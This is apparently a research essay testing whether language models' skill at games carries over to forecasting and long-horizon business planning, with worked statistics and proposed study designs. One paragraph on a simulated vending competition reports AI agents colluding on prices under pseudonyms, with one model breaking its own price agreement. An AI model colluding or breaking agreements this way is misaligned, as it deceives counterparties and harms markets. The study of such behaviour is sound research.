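Training against a fixed expert narrowed the model's ability the most. A copy that learned Kuhn poker this way scored 76% when moving first in that game but zero in all five others, including another poker game. The zeros suggest that it could no longer give usable answers in those games.

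### Luck, ceilings and a fair test

In the self-play study, training on a game raised the win rate by 39 points at tic-tac-toe, 27 at Kuhn poker and 24 at negotiation. Luck reduces measured gains, so this order is weak evidence that calculation is easier to train. Suppose chance alone decides half the matches in a card game, and a model improves from winning 50% to 90% of the other half. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to only 70%, whereas the same improvement in a game without luck would raise it by 40 points. Measured gains are also smaller in any game the model already plays well, because its score has less room to rise.

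The evidence supports a narrow version of claim 5. Training on one game carries over to games with similar rules, at least in some directions, and training a base model on almost any game makes it better at unrelated problems. There is only weak evidence that better calculation improves bargaining, or the reverse. Longer reasoning helps both in bargaining games and in games where the answer can be calculated. It probably helps more in the second kind, but that comparison rests on few models and on bargaining scores that mostly reward cooperation.

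A fair test would start from one model that already reasons and follows formats well, and train separate copies on a board game, a bargaining game and non-strategic problems with equally long instructions. Each copy would get the same amount of training and the same thinking budget. The harness would supply the position and the legal moves, so that misreading the board would not be counted as poor strategy. Each kind of training would need to be run several times, because Yuan and colleagues' Hanabi scores suggest that single runs can mislead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data (2026)* makes a related argument for experimenting with chess: general models already do well at mathematics and coding after years of work on training data, which makes it hard to isolate what new training adds.

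The researchers would then test every copy on unseen games of both kinds, against opponents that are neither too weak nor too strong, and measure improvement in Elo points or as a share of the available gain. If strategic ability is one trait that training can raise, the copy trained on the board game should do better at bargaining than the copy trained on non-strategic problems, and the copy trained on bargaining should do better at board games than the copy trained on non-strategic problems. If all three improve equally, the gain came from something more general than strategy.

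## Whether forecasting and long-horizon planning go with skill at games

If strategic capability is one general trait, a model with more of it should do better at predicting elections and running a business as well as at poker, because all three require looking ahead under uncertainty. Forecasting scores do rise with general capability, though the correlation is weaker than for most benchmarks. Hardly anyone has compared models' forecasting or planning with their skill at games, and the one comparison that allows a proper correlation covers nine old models.

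Forecasting and planning lack some features of games. A game has written rules, usually an opponent, and a result within hours, while a forecaster has no opponent, must decide which facts matter, and may wait months for the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard of ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters.

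A simulated business has fixed rules, but most are hidden from the agent, which has to learn how customers respond to prices by selling to them. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a startup for 500 simulated days in a market where the effects of a decision arrive late and depend on other decisions.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

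Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Bluffing often helps a poker player, but misreporting a probability makes a forecaster's expected score worse.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts the Brier score into a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50%, and perfect foresight is 100%. The paper puts superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, at 70.6% and the best AI entries at 67.9%. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. It last collected superforecasters'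 predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

These rankings are hard to compare with game ratings because many entries are more than a single model. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its score is weak evidence of how well any one of those models would forecast alone.

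Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from databases and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A forecaster can do well on the market questions by copying the current price. *The copier line* analyzed 423,396 forecasts on market questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying the price. A model with no forecasting skill could therefore outrank most entries by copying the price.

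### Forecasting and general capability

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting on Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, which avoids the wait for real events. Software played out 11 games. Models read a report on each game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns, such as whether one side would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The models did not play, so the test does not measure their skill at the game.

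Lee and colleagues compared these forecasts with ForecastBench scores on database questions and with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability:

| Measures compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench and the capabilities index | 23 | 0.68 |
| Freeciv forecasts and the capabilities index | 31 | 0.48 |
| Freeciv forecasts and ForecastBench | 30 | 0.43 |

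By comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and individual benchmarks, partly because it computes the index from those benchmarks.

The two forecasting tests share little beyond general capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for general capability, is (0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)), or about 0.16. This is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, and with about 30 models it is indistinguishable from zero. For questions only 30 turns ahead, the two tests correlate at 0.63 and the partial correlation is about 0.35, still not clearly above zero. If two forecasting tests share so little, forecasting scores are unlikely to reveal much skill, beyond general capability, that forecasting shares with chess.

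The link with general capability can even reverse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of a single probability, such as how much gold a civilisation would hold later in the game. They scored the answers with a rule that in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a value of z or less, y is the true value, and the term in square brackets is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true value is 200 gold and two models each give a 10% chance of more than 1,000. Both score 0.01 on the yes-or-no question of whether the total will pass 1,000. But if the first model puts that 10% on totals just above 1,000 and the second spreads it up to 50,000, this rule penalises the second far more.

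At the shortest horizon, more capable models made better forecasts under this rule, with a correlation of 0.67. At the longest horizon, 210 turns ahead, they made worse ones, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The more capable models noticed that a quantity was growing fast and extended the growth too far, so they were badly wrong when a war or collapse ended it. On the yes-or-no questions, scored with the Brier rule, the correlation stayed positive at 0.45.

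Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated epidemics. More capable models did worse when cases grew exponentially and then fell (−0.62), and better when cases grew linearly before a similar fall (0.61). The strongest models in the study score only slightly above GPT-5 on the capabilities index, so newer models may no longer have this problem. Still, a single forecasting score would not show this large difference between kinds of question.

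*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested business forecasting by measuring how well models' predictions about new ventures matched the money the ventures went on to raise. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, made better predictions. For each standard deviation increase in score, the correlation between predictions and results was about 0.15 higher. Scores on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, which test general knowledge and programming, had no statistically significant relation with accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a relation.

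### Good forecasters that play board games badly

One of the two AI entries that Kučinskas and colleagues list at 67.9% is a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20. In the November Game Arena tables in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Grok 4.20 ranks 27th of 39 at chess and 35th at checkers. Many of the models above it are newer, but two older OpenAI models are also ahead of it, o3 by 268 points at chess and GPT-5 mini by 256 points at checkers. The forecasting entry may have had search tools or other help that Grok 4.20 lacked in the games.

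GPT-4.5, an earlier leader at forecasting, shows a similar contrast. It was the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. It is not a reasoning model, and in *LLM Chess* non-reasoning models won almost no games, even against an opponent making random moves. Forecasting probably depends more than chess on broad knowledge and a sense of how often things happen, and less on long calculation.

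Two examples are too few to show a correlation, and these two are striking partly because they come from the top of a table. A better test is already possible, because eight of the models that made Freeciv forecasts for Lee and colleagues also played chess in the September Game Arena study. Nobody has published a comparison of the two sets of results.

### Running a simulated business

Researchers usually score long-horizon planning by what an agent has at the end of a run, such as money or completed objectives, or by how often it wins. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which built the test, estimates that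 a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

Adding rivals makes running a vending machine more like a game. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on the same street and email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Sol beat Opus 5 at bargaining in Game Arena, so bargaining skill did not decide the vending contest.

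*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small coffee industry in which six agents act as farmers, roasters and retailers and trade with one another for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. At chess, Astra ranks third of 39 and Sonnet 5.5 ranks 22nd, a gap of 652 Elo points, which predicts that Astra would score about 98% against Sonnet 5.5.

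Skill at software work may explain why Claude models do better in business simulations than at chess. The agents in CoffeeBench are coding agents, and Chen and colleagues found that the strongest agents in their simulated startup wrote programs to predict when customers would leave and how much cash they would have left. This fits the computer-use and office-work component that Epoch AI calls "Claudiness". A business simulation may therefore measure programming and data analysis as much as planning. But two leading models in two simulations are weak evidence, and final balances can't show which skill produced them.

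### Long single-player games

The games Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire test planning over many hours without a rival. In Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI could separate two parts of planning, the first of which is managing resources from turn to turn. Hazards remove cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to hazards and plays about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts 5.3 rounds. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted 7.7 rounds.

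The second part is choosing a deck before play begins. Epoch AI estimates that the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, yet the models tried few of the 32 basic types. Newer models did not explore more decks, and Opus 4.8 tried at most a quarter as many as Opus 4.1. Models could therefore improve their play within a day without getting better at exploring options across days.

Learning across attempts has since improved. By October, Epoch AI had found that, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. In most of the head-to-head games described so far, a model starts each match with no memory of the last, so being good at learning from experience would not raise its rating.

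The capabilities index includes Earthborne Rangers, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of how closely planning follows general capability. None of the business simulations has a published correlation with general capability.

Win rates in Slay the Spire, a card game in which a player builds a deck while fighting through a tower, can depend heavily on the difficulty level. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that agents with software designed for the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. Agents that Epoch AI tested on the original game did better. Because no agent won at the higher level in the sequel, those results can't show whether success at the game is linked to skill at chess.

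### An early attempt to test planning and games together

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, put formal planning, board games, a cooperative card game and negotiation in one framework. The planning part has 1,280 problems in which a model gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must write out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. At chess, every model lost every game to the engine Stockfish, so a more useful measure is how often a model's move was among the engine's top three. Nine models have both scores:

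| Model | Planning problems solved (rank) | Chess moves in the engine's top three (rank) | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6% (1) | 45.9% (4) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 51.3% (2) | 52.8% (1) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% (3) | 47.8% (3) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% (4) | 49.5% (2) | 4 |
| o1-mini | 13.2% (5) | 36.5% (6) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% (6) | 32.2% (8) | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% (7) | 25.4% (9) | 4 |
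| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.6% (8) | 38.7% (5) | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2% (9) | 35.9% (7) | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(9 × 80), or 0.70. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.81 between planning and the cooperative card game Hanabi, for the eight models that could play it, and −0.04 between planning and Connect Four. The Connect Four measure is weak, though, because there are at most seven possible moves and even random play would often pick one of the best three.

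The positive correlations may come from training to reason rather than from a strategic trait. Four of the nine models are reasoning models, and they take four of the top five places in planning. The planning problems are also much shorter than a simulated year of business, so the result doesn't show that models that play chess well also run a simulated vending machine business well.

The most discussed finding comes from Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers in which players make private deals and then move at the same time. When Yao and colleagues let four models negotiate, o1 finished with 10 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, compared with 17 without negotiation. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17. They conclude that intense social interaction makes o1's reasoning less coherent.

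Their figures support a weaker conclusion. With negotiation, o1 gave fewer orders and took less territory, but the success rate of its attacks rose from 44% to 83%. In a separate six-player setting, other players accepted 65% of its proposals, the highest rate of any model. Negotiation also lets weaker players unite against the strongest, so o1 could have lost territory even if its reasoning was sound. The territory counts appear to come from single games, so luck could explain part of the drop.

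These models are now far behind. Llama 3.3 came a distant last in Shadarevian and colleagues' card games. Even o3, a successor to o1, trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 717 points in Game Arena's chess table, which gives o3 an expected score of under 2% against Gemini. Yao and colleagues found that language models struggle with long plans and with negotiation, but that finding describes early 2025, and the correlations from that period may no longer hold.

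### The missing comparison

No published study has tested the same current models on real-world forecasting questions, a long-running simulated business and a set of competitive games. We therefore don't know whether models that do better at games than their general capability predicts also do better than it predicts at forecasting or planning, as claim 3 requires of a trait that covers all three. We also don't know whether an average over many games, which predicted results in six unfamiliar games well, would predict profit over a simulated year, as claim 4 requires.

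Researchers could answer both questions with existing tests. They would need to run the 20 or 30 models that already have game ratings through one forecasting test and one business simulation, giving every model the same tools and repeating the simulation several times per model to reduce the effect of luck.
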